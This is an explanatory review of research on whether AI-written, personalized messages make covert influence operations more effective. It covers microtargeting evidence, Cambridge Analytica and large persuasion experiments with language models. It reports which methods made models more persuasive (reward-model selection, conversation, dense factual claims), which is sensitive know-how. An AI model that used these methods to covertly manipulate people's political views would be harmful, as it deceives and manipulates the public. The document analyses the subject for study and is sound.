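# How cheap personalization by AI changes the economics of influence operations

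## What are influence operations and personalization, and how is their effect measured?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory (Goldstein et al., 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*). These operations used to need many people to write material, translate it and answer replies. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do that writing very cheaply. They can also write a different message for each reader or converse with each one separately. Whether this makes influence operations more worthwhile depends on how much the tailoring adds to persuasion and what else an operator has to pay for.

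### Who runs influence operations

Definitions of influence operations differ mostly over who counts as an operator. Goldstein and colleagues define them as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience", whoever makes the effort and whether or not the message is true. The Atlantic Council (2021) defines "geopolitical" operations more narrowly, as only those that a state coordinates or supports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigates misuse of its products, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the broad definition. The broad definition is better for a question about costs, because a state-only definition leaves out the operators with the least money, and cheap writing might matter most to them.

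The operators fall roughly into three groups. States act through intelligence services, state media and propaganda institutions. Private firms sell influence operations to clients, who can then deny involvement; this is known as influence-as-a-service. Domestic campaigners, political or commercial, target the public in their own country. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to then President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons. The groups overlap, since a government can hire a firm, and some operators fit none of them well, such as an opposition movement in exile that Anthropic lists among its recent cases. Any of these operators can rent a language model from its developer, who may notice the misuse, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

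An influence operation conceals who is behind it, so a party that signs its own leaflets is not running one, however misleading the leaflets are. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* also includes openness about origin as one of its three criteria, along with the quality of the content and what it calls on people to do. The distinction between open and covert campaigns matters less for measurement, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a covert campaign that somebody else controls. Most evidence on persuasion therefore comes from experiments with ordinary political arguments and charity appeals. That evidence covers only part of what operators want. Some try to stir up people who already agree, or to distract an audience from an awkward story, and neither requires changing anyone's mind.

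### Targeting, personalization and conversation

In an invented example, a haulage company poses as a residents' association to persuade people in a city to oppose a planned charge for driving into the centre. Its generic message reads: "The charge will cost a daily driver £1,500 a year, and the council has not explained where the money will go."

Targeting means choosing who receives a message. The company sends that sentence, unchanged, to car-owning households in the outer suburbs but not to cyclists downtown.

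Personalization, or tailoring, changes the message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient. A language model given the profile of a nurse who works nights might write that the last bus leaves before the shift ends, so the charge amounts to a tax on going to work. Microtargeting is older and needs no language model. The company prepares perhaps six versions in advance and uses several personal attributes, such as age, occupation and car ownership, to decide which one each person gets. Microtargeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used the Facebook data of millions of people to target political advertisements in 2016.

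In a live conversation, the nurse might reply that the air outside the local school is filthy. The model could then concede the point and argue that the road by the school lies outside the charging zone. It can do this without a profile because the nurse has just supplied the information. Conversation and personalization are therefore separate factors, and an experiment that combines them may attribute the effect of one to the other.

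*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. The experiment randomly assigned Americans to a generic message, a message tailored to their answers on a background questionnaire, one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with a model, or one of the control groups. The model argued directly in one kind of conversation and drew out the person's own reasons for changing position in the other. Because the model that argued directly also had the questionnaire answers, comparing its conversation with the generic message combines the effects of tailoring and of conversation. The tailored message is a fairer comparison for measuring what the exchange itself adds.

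Researchers use the terms for personalized messages inconsistently. Argyle and colleagues call their tailored message "microtargeted", although the model wrote a new one for each person. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, uses "targeting" only for deliberately matching a message, its source or its setting to the recipient, not for merely choosing an audience. Health researchers distinguish targeted messages, which go to subgroups, from tailored ones, which go to specific individuals (*Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*). Campaigns adapted messages to their audiences long before AI. Druckman recounts that Harry Truman's 1948 presidential campaign sent observers ahead of the candidate's train to find out what worried each town. That took staff for every stop, whereas a language model needs only some data about the recipient.

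### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose that 40 in every 100 residents of the invented city who receive no message oppose the charge. The figure is 43 among those who read a human copywriter's message and 45 among those who read a language model's message, whether generic or tailored.

The tailored message has a persuasive effect of 5 percentage points compared with no message. It is 2 points more persuasive than the copywriter's text, but no more persuasive than the model's own generic text. This last difference is the personalization gain, the extra persuasive effect of a tailored message over the best generic one from the same source. Because the gain here is zero, a newspaper could truthfully report that personalized AI messages change minds and are more persuasive than human writers' messages, even though the tailoring contributed to neither result.

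Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. A human had written three and a language model the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody quite different. Readers could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. In the first of two studies, the model's posts raised slightly more than the human ones, but correctly tailored posts did no better than generic ones, so a model can have an advantage over human writers even when tailoring adds nothing. The second study, which used different human writers, did find a gain from tailoring. The literature review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that AI has beaten human persuaders in several experiments, while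 the findings on personalization conflict.

Tailoring can make a message more persuasive only if people differ in which argument moves them, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) explain in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. If the cost of the charge is the strongest argument for nurses, pensioners and shopkeepers alike, a good generic message already uses it, and tailoring might add little. In their experiment, one group read nothing, a second read an argument of about 200 words that the model had written without any personal data, a third read one written from the reader's true attributes, and a fourth read one written from false attributes. If the messages based on false attributes persuade as well as those based on true ones, their effect does not come from the fit with the reader.

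Comparing AI with humans raises the problem of which humans to choose. The writers in Caffier and colleagues' first study had academic training in behavioural science, and those in the second were members of the public with a financial incentive; none were professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited a much wider range of people: random members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed, because an AI may win just by supplying more text. None of their conditions compared a tailored AI with a generic one, so their study is relevant to the second comparison but not the third.

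### What a percentage point means

A persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who got the message and a control group, which shows what would have happened anyway. Goldstein and colleagues offer the Soviet HIV story as a case where impact is traceable, citing a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans believed the claim. But some of them might have believed it without any Soviet effort, and there is no unexposed group to show how many. Experiments solve this problem by assigning people to the two groups at random, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they received.

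Control groups vary between studies. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the control group went straight to the opinion questions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) showed its control group a video on an unrelated subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about something non-political. The last two designs are stricter because they also remove any effect of simply taking part in the activity.

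Studies use "percentage points" for two different measures, and reports seldom stress the difference. Some studies count the share of people who support a policy, so a rise of 5 points means that five more people in every hundred now support it. Others average everyone's answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rise of 5 points could mean that everyone became slightly more favorable and nobody moved from opposition to support. Only the first measure translates directly into a number of persuaded people, and that number is a net one, because some people may move the other way.

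Researchers sometimes also ask readers how persuasive they find a message, but this measure deserves more suspicion. Chen and colleagues argue that such ratings rarely track how much a message changes people's opinions.

Nearly all the experiments with language models are survey experiments, in which paid volunteers read a text or hold a conversation on a survey platform, then answer questions minutes later. A field experiment instead randomizes whom a campaign contacts in ordinary life and later measures opinions or behaviour in both groups. It costs more and gives noisier results, but its conditions are much closer to those an operator would face. Argyle and colleagues warn that effects like theirs might shrink where other things compete for attention. The field discount is the share of a survey effect that remains in ordinary life. A discount of one half would turn a 6-point effect into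 a 3-point effect.

An operator who wants to sway an election needs the effect to last until polling day, but most experiments stop measuring within an hour. Researchers can only measure how the effect decays by asking participants the same questions again later, as Chen and colleagues did after five weeks in the first of their two studies. One weakness of this follow-up is that about a third of the participants did not come back, so the researchers had to check that the people who dropped out of each group were similar.

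### Exposure and acceptance

All of this concerns people who have already read the message. Political scientists have long split persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The best-known version is in John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), Zaller already treated the split as standard and added a second, opposing stream of messages, which most experiments leave out.

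Magazinnik summarizes two of the book's axioms in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The first is that people who engage more with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. The second is that people resist arguments that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. So the people whom political messages reach most easily are often the best equipped to reject them, while those who might accept them are paying attention to something else.

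In the model's third step, people answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that come readily to mind, and recent ones come first. An argument read two minutes ago is still fresh, which is one more reason to expect immediate effects to fade. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the core of the model but thought the book had made too much of opinions voiced in surveys. Voters often repeat their party's position to an interviewer and then give it little weight when they vote.

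Survey experiments pay people to read, so they skip exposure, the step of getting a person to see the message or enter the conversation at all. Chen and colleagues make this their main complaint about research on AI persuasion, since real campaigns spend heavily just to be noticed.

The cost per net persuaded person combines the two steps by dividing total spending by the number of people whose position changed because of it. Suppose the haulage company contacts 10,000 residents, 300 of them enter a conversation, and the conversation raises opposition to the charge by 5 points among those 300. The company has gained 15 people. Its cost per net persuaded person is its total spending, including the money spent on the 9,700 residents who never replied, divided by 15. Doubling the number of residents who enter a conversation would help exactly as much as doubling the conversation's effect.

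Personalization could increase exposure or acceptance. Health researchers report that people read tailored material more thoroughly, and a message that mentions night shifts may get a nurse's attention where a generic one would not. An experiment that requires everyone to read the message cannot detect this effect, so if it finds no gain from personalization, it rules out a benefit in acceptance but not in exposure.

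### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover a real operation have no control group and usually no opinion data, but they can see where the material spread. *The Breakout Scale*, a Brookings paper by the investigator Ben Nimmo, uses that spread to sort operations into six categories. Anthropic and others now use the scale to rate the operations they expose.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
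|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

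The Breakout Scale is useful because outsiders can apply it immediately, using evidence that others can check. This is possible because it does not measure changes in behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. A story that newspapers pick up to debunk could therefore reach Category Four without persuading any readers. Counting clicks and shares does not solve this problem, since Goldstein and colleagues consider them inadequate measures of influence. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks, including the Breakout Scale, that define "impact" differently.

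Nimmo designed the scale for operations that seek a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it falls short where an operator builds relationships or an AI talks to people one at a time. If the haulage company persuaded 500 residents through private messages on a single app, the operation would still rank near the bottom of the scale, because nothing would spread beyond those conversations.

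## How much did political microtargeting achieve before language models?

Campaigns spent roughly two decades matching messages to voters before language models could write a new message for each one. Their results are a useful baseline for AI personalization, because language models let a campaign afford more messages but don't change how much voters differ in which messages they respond to. If those differences are small, writing a million versions of a message will work little better than writing six.

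### What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what investigators found

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of SCL, a British group of companies. The firm claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. It told campaigns that it could predict a voter's personality from such data and choose advertisements to suit.

The personality predictions came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose Facebook app included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used the quiz results to work out which Facebook likes went with which traits, then predicted the traits of friends who hadn't taken the quiz. SCL matched these predictions to its own records on about 30 million American voters.

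Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and tried to reconstruct its work. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described a fairly ordinary data business. The firm did most of its modelling with free, widely used software, and the ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. The firm's claim to have 5,000 data points per person looked exaggerated. One supplier had provided 3,000 items on each of 100 million people, but the personality inventories covered only ten items on each of 30 million. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public. The ICO also found that the firm had played no part in Britain's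 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a pro-Leave party.

These findings make the firm's boasts hard to believe, but they do not measure its effect on voters. The ICO was looking for breaches of data law. It suspected that some of Kogan's data had played a role in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used it. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's communications, which the UK authorities had already seized. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, later told a UK Parliament committee that the senators had never asked her office for the evidence. Neither inquiry had a control group, so neither could have shown whether the advertisements changed any votes.

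### Advertisements matched to personality

Commercial advertising provides better evidence on the underlying idea. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people in total. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes associated with a trait. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted.

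| Product | Comparison | Result per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Advertisements matched or mismatched to extraversion | 15 purchases against 10 |
| Crossword app | Advertisements matched or mismatched to openness to experience | 661 installs against 507 |
| Puzzle game | Advertisement tailored to introverts, or the company's standard one, both shown to a mostly introverted audience | 374 installs against 324 |

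Matz and colleagues correctly reported up to 50% more purchases, but that amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. The difference would still matter to a retailer, because a sale cost about £8 with matched advertisements and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones. But buying a cosmetic or installing a game is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in a 2018 letter, *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements. They chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery algorithm chose which members of each audience saw which advertisement, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. People who saw the matched advertisement might therefore have already been more likely to buy.

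The crossword results give some reason to take this objection seriously. Nearly all the effect came from the audience low in openness, where the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926. In the audience high in openness, the two advertisements reached similar numbers of people, and install rates hardly differed. This pattern doesn't prove the objection, because budgets or prices could also have produced the uneven reach.

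The platforms' own A/B tests, which compare two advertisements on separate groups of users, would not have solved the problem, because platforms deliver each advertisement to a different mix of users even during the test (Braun and Schwartz, 2024, *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*). Some later evidence does support matching by personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political advertisements matched to personality kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people. The effect may well be real, but the Facebook campaigns don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

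### When matching can help

Since matching depends on people differing in which message works best on them, those differences set a limit on what it can add. Write τ(m, x) for the effect of message m on person x, in percentage points. A campaign that knows nothing about individuals does best by sending everyone the message with the highest average effect. A campaign with perfect knowledge would send each person the message that moves that person most. The difference between the two results is the targeting gain, where E stands for the average over the whole audience:

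**Targeting gain = E[max over m of τ(m, x)] − max over m of E[τ(m, x)]**

Suppose the haulage company in the invented city has two messages against the driving charge, and its audience consists of two equally large groups.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Message B for everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The better message for each group | 3 | 3 | 3 |

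The best single message gives 2.5 points and matching gives 3, so the targeting gain is half a point, or 20%. The gain can never be negative for a campaign with perfect knowledge, because it could always send everyone the same message, but it can easily be zero. If message A moved the groups by 5 and 1 points and message B moved them by 4 and 0, group 1 would be much easier to persuade, but A would be better for both groups. The campaign should then concentrate on group 1, using only message A.

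In the table, matched messages beat mismatched ones by one point (3 against 2), which is twice the gain from targeting. Two of the three Facebook campaigns by Matz and colleagues used this comparison, which makes targeting look more effective. Only the puzzle game campaign compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, and the tailored one did about 15% better.

A real campaign also has to guess who belongs to which group. If the haulage company guesses correctly for a share p of its audience, its average effect is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. With 70% accuracy the effect is 2.7 points, so the gain over a single message shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. With 50% accuracy the gain disappears, and below that a single message would work better. Cambridge Analytica's guesses were probably inaccurate, which would have been a serious weakness even if its theory of personality was right.

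### Experiments that measured the gain

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain from targeting against a demanding baseline. They first ran a survey experiment with more than 23,000 Americans (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). Each participant saw either one video advertisement about a policy or only basic information about it. The policy was either universal basic income or an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers then used a machine learning model to estimate which advertisements worked best on which people.

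In the second phase, the researchers assigned more than 5,000 new participants to a control group or to one of three strategies for choosing an advertisement: showing the one that had performed best overall, showing one at random, or showing the one the model predicted would work best on that person. The model's predictions were based on one to four personal characteristics.

Choosing which advertisement to show each person by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more characteristics added no benefit. The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

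This is the best evidence from before language models that matching can work, because it compares matched messages with the best generic message rather than with a badly matched one. It also suggests that campaigns can get the benefit without detailed profiles, since a person's party is often easy to find or guess. The extra characteristics may have failed to help because they reveal little about which message suits a person, or because even 23,000 participants are too few to detect a benefit once the model divides them by age, ideology and moral values together.

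A campaign needs to run a large experiment before it can match messages to voters. The researcher David Rand points out that a company selling goods can see whether people bought them and keep adjusting its advertisements. Political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback on attitudes or votes.

A smaller experiment produced a much more dramatic number. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, recruited Americans online on 28 October 2020, a few days before the presidential election. The first 1,500 each saw one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random, on topics including gun rights, Biden's son Hunter and the treatment of veterans. A standard algorithm was trained on their responses and nine characteristics, such as age, income and ideology. The next 900 participants each saw the advertisement that the algorithm predicted would do Biden most harm.

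Matching raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points and cut the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points among 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted. It had no significant effect among participants as a whole.

There are two good reasons to discount these figures. First, the study compared targeting with a randomly chosen advertisement instead of the best single one. Jacobs-Harukawa addresses this by showing that the algorithm used all five advertisements about equally often, and attributes 98% of the effect to better matching. So the algorithm didn't do better just by showing a strong advertisement more often, but showing one advertisement to everybody might still have captured part of the gain. Second, the two groups took the survey one after the other instead of being randomly assigned, although the switch took less than an hour and the groups looked similar.

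The small sample is a bigger problem. With a few hundred people, an estimate must be large to reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to exaggerate the effect. The result for voting intention also lost significance under a different statistical model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the reasoning behind the targeting gain than for its estimated size of seven points.

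### How much campaigns persuade anyone

A 70% improvement matters little if the original effect is tiny. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of Swayable, a company that tests political advertisements for campaigns on the American left. The archive covers 146 survey experiments, which tested 617 advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 elections on more than 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed.

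The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races for Congress and other offices, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured immediately after viewing, and the researchers expect much smaller ones in ordinary life.

The advertisements' true effects also varied, with a standard deviation roughly half the average, so advertisements 50% more or less effective than average were common. Theories about tone, emotion or the choice of speaker hardly predicted which would do best, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than a tenth of its media budget on tests. An advertisement one standard deviation above the 2020 average for lower offices would have an effect of 1.7 points instead of 1.2, an improvement of about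 40% that requires no data about individual voters. Campaigns that test their advertisements already have this gain, so matching advertisements to individual voters has to add to it.

Targeting helps only if different advertisements work best on different people, not merely if some advertisements work better than others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small*, and found across 59 experiments that effects varied little between people or between advertisements. They concluded that campaigns should think carefully before spending money on tailoring. Jacobs-Harukawa replies that party was the only personal characteristic they examined, so their tests could have missed differences that appear only when characteristics are combined. This objection to their tests is fair, but Tappin and colleagues later combined characteristics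 and gained nothing from doing so.

Field experiments give an even lower estimate. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing experiments with nine new ones run with a national canvassing organisation. Its best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and canvassing on whom Americans vote for in a general election is zero. Its best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, based on less evidence.

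Kalla and Broockman's explanation for this result is that by polling day most voters have heard the arguments they care to remember and fall back on party loyalty. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain it, because the experiments randomized individual voters and an opponent had no way of knowing which ones to target in response.

They found two exceptions. Contact many months before an election often had an immediate effect, but the effect faded before polling day. Campaigns also persuaded people when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who might object. The canvassing organisation found these voters by running large experiments early in the campaign, then moved its staff to the groups that had responded. Targeting succeeded here in the sense of choosing whom to contact, but it required expensive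 trials because the persuadable groups were hard to predict.

Persuasion also worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label. The estimate of zero effect therefore applies to the choice between parties in American general elections, not to every political question.

Some practitioners thought that such experiments tested too little. A prominent pollster compared them to checking whether a single potato chip had affected somebody's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an eight-month campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million on social media advertising against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. The researchers compared official turnout records for about 1.7 million voters in the treatment group with those of almost 300,000 whom Acronym had deliberately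 left out. The treatment group received an average of 754 advertisement impressions per person.

The programme had no effect on average turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump, but only the difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe whom people voted for, so the programme might have persuaded some voters without changing turnout. Extreme claims about digital advertising are still hard to defend given these results, because few covert operators could show each person anywhere near 754 advertisements.

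### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not overturned this conclusion, though one study offers evidence against it. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, examined the 2016 election using data that earlier researchers lacked. About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the Facebook ads they saw in the final six weeks before the election. The researchers identified 59,771 ads, some of them from Russia's Internet Research Agency, that seemed likely to discourage people from voting. They matched participants to official turnout records.

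Adjusted for 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.8% among those who had not. The gap was much wider in the groups the advertisers had concentrated on, reaching 17 points among non-white voters in mostly minority counties of closely contested states.

If the advertisements caused these differences, covert targeting was far more powerful than the experiments imply, but this study was observational. Kim and colleagues argue that users do not self-select into exposure because they do not choose which advertisements they see. However, targeting by advertisers and Facebook's algorithm affects who sees them, and it may reflect signs of political disengagement that the 35 characteristics miss. The researchers ran several checks, including a placebo test with 2012 turnout, and judged that hidden factors were unlikely to explain the result. Their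 choice of comparison group matters more, because people who had seen suppression advertisements did not differ significantly in turnout from people who had seen no political advertisements. Part of the gap may therefore reflect ordinary political advertising reaching people who were more likely to vote, or encouraging them to vote.

The researchers also convert their estimate to 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is close to 1.9% of all Americans of voting age, so the figure would be right only if every adult had seen the ads.

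Randomized field experiments find smaller effects, or effects that depend on exposure. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment during the 2024 American elections. Following mainly political creators shifted views of Republicans and Trump among participants who were given quizzes as an incentive to keep watching. Simply recommending the same creators had no clear effect. This suggests that prolonged exposure to a chosen creator can change views, but that the main difficulty is getting people to watch.

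Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and mostly concerns behaviour, not opinions. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three British trials, across two elections, in which ads failed to increase registration among under-registered groups. The more recent *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found small effects in the field, this time from language models.

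### Do small effects decide close elections?

People who think microtargeting matters often accept that its effects are small, but argue that election margins can be even smaller. Their arithmetic is correct. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 0.27 points, so he would have lost the state if about 0.14% of its voters had switched from him to Clinton.

Matching seems unlikely to have supplied those voters. The average presidential advertisement in Hewitt and colleagues' archive moved vote choice by 0.8 points immediately after viewing. If matching added another 70%, as in Tappin and colleagues' favourable case, it would contribute a little under 0.6 points. About a quarter of that extra effect would have to last until polling day if the advertisements reached every voter in Michigan, or half if they reached half the voters. Yet Kalla and Broockman's average effect for campaign contact as a whole,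 of which matching is only a part, is zero.

Larger estimates make the reply look stronger than it is. Jacobs-Harukawa argues that a 7.1-point loss among unaligned voters could have reversed Biden's 0.3-point victory in Arizona in 2020, where about 35% of registered voters were unaligned. If the effect applied to all of them, Biden would lose about 2.5 points overall, so even a much smaller effect could have reversed the result. But the estimate comes from a sample of 586 people, and the study did not measure how quickly the effect faded.

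*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) makes a similar argument, based on an estimate that matching advertisements to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. The study counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, which is weak evidence of how they will vote.

The Acronym programme allows a more direct test. About 523,000 people in the experiment leaned towards Biden and 513,000 towards Trump. If all of them had received the advertising, the estimated effects imply that roughly 2,100 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners would have voted. Even if everyone voted as they leaned, Biden's margin would have grown by only about 3,600 votes across five states, while his margin in Arizona alone was about 10,500. Acronym spent almost sixty times the roughly $150,000 that Russia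 spent on Facebook advertising in 2016, and Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's advertising changed turnout enough to affect the outcome.

The reply also starts from elections already known to have been close. An operator has to pay beforehand, without knowing which state will decide the election or by what margin. Hewitt and colleagues find in simulations that a campaign able to reach millions of people could decide a close race by choosing a better advertisement. That favours rich campaigns that test their advertisements well over small ones that have detailed profiles of voters.

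Local ballot measures are a more promising case for a small operator. The electorate may number only tens of thousands, voters have no party label to guide them, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade people in such contests. The haulage company's fight over a driving charge would be an example. Tappin and colleagues' work on policy attitudes is closer to this situation than any presidential experiment, but they measured survey opinions rather than votes.

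## How much does personalization add in large political experiments with language models?

Tappin and colleagues could match each person only to an existing advertisement. A language model can write a new message for each person, but if people differ only slightly in which arguments persuade them, personalization might still add just a fraction of a percentage point. A survey of two or three thousand people would probably be too small to detect that.

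### A study of 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran studies big enough to detect a gain that small. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three studies of adults in the United Kingdom, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The studies used 19 models, ranging from small open-weight models to the most advanced commercial ones of early 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

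Each participant rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. They then talked with a model whose task was to persuade them to accept the position. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but on average stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. The effects are differences in average rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, not shares of people who changed sides.

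The researchers decided at random whether the model would have personal data about the participant. They also gave it one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or simply be as persuasive as possible.

### Three ways of using personal data

The simplest method added the participant's starting score and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. For a model arguing with the night-shift nurse about the driving charge, the instructions would include from the start how strongly she supported it and why.

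Another method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. Around half of these came with personal data: the starting score, the written explanation and nine characteristics, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

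The most elaborate method used a second model, called a reward model, to choose the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. In the personalized version, the reward model also had the participant's data, so it could select the reply most likely to persuade that person. This comes close to directly measuring how much targeting adds.

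Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64). A conversation without personal data had an effect of 8.5 points, so personalization made the models about 5% more persuasive.

The 0.43 is an average of eleven estimates, one for each combination of study, type of model and training. They range from −0.20 to 0.94 points, though the confidence intervals of the least precise ones extend to about two. Four are statistically significant on their own. The elaborate method may have worked a little better than the others. The four estimates that involve a reward model have a precision-weighted average of about 0.7 points, compared with a little under 0.4 for the other seven, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

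Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that tailoring works, and that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. The second conclusion fits the older evidence from political advertising. They also point out that small effects can matter when a campaign reaches enough people. However, their generic baseline averages over all eight sets of instructions, some of which worked much better than others. For a campaign that already uses the best generic instructions, personal data could add more or less than 0.43.

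### Other changes mattered more

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive, which puts the gain from personalization in proportion.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |
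| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computation used in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |

Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 41% figure seems inconsistent with their other figures, since an increase of 2.94 points over 6.1 is 48%. Either way, the advantage is several times larger than the gain from personal data.

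The figure for model size is less certain. It comes from a line fitted through all the models, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from size among the commercial models alone. Two versions of GPT-4o were presumably the same size and differed in how OpenAI had trained them afterwards. They were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in scale.

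For operators with little money, the most important result is that the reward model made small models more persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matches the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost no persuasive effect. A small operator would have difficulty repeating this result, because training the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured opinions before and after.

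Facts seem to explain much of the pattern. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to supply information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, using all the information the models had about a person added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims.

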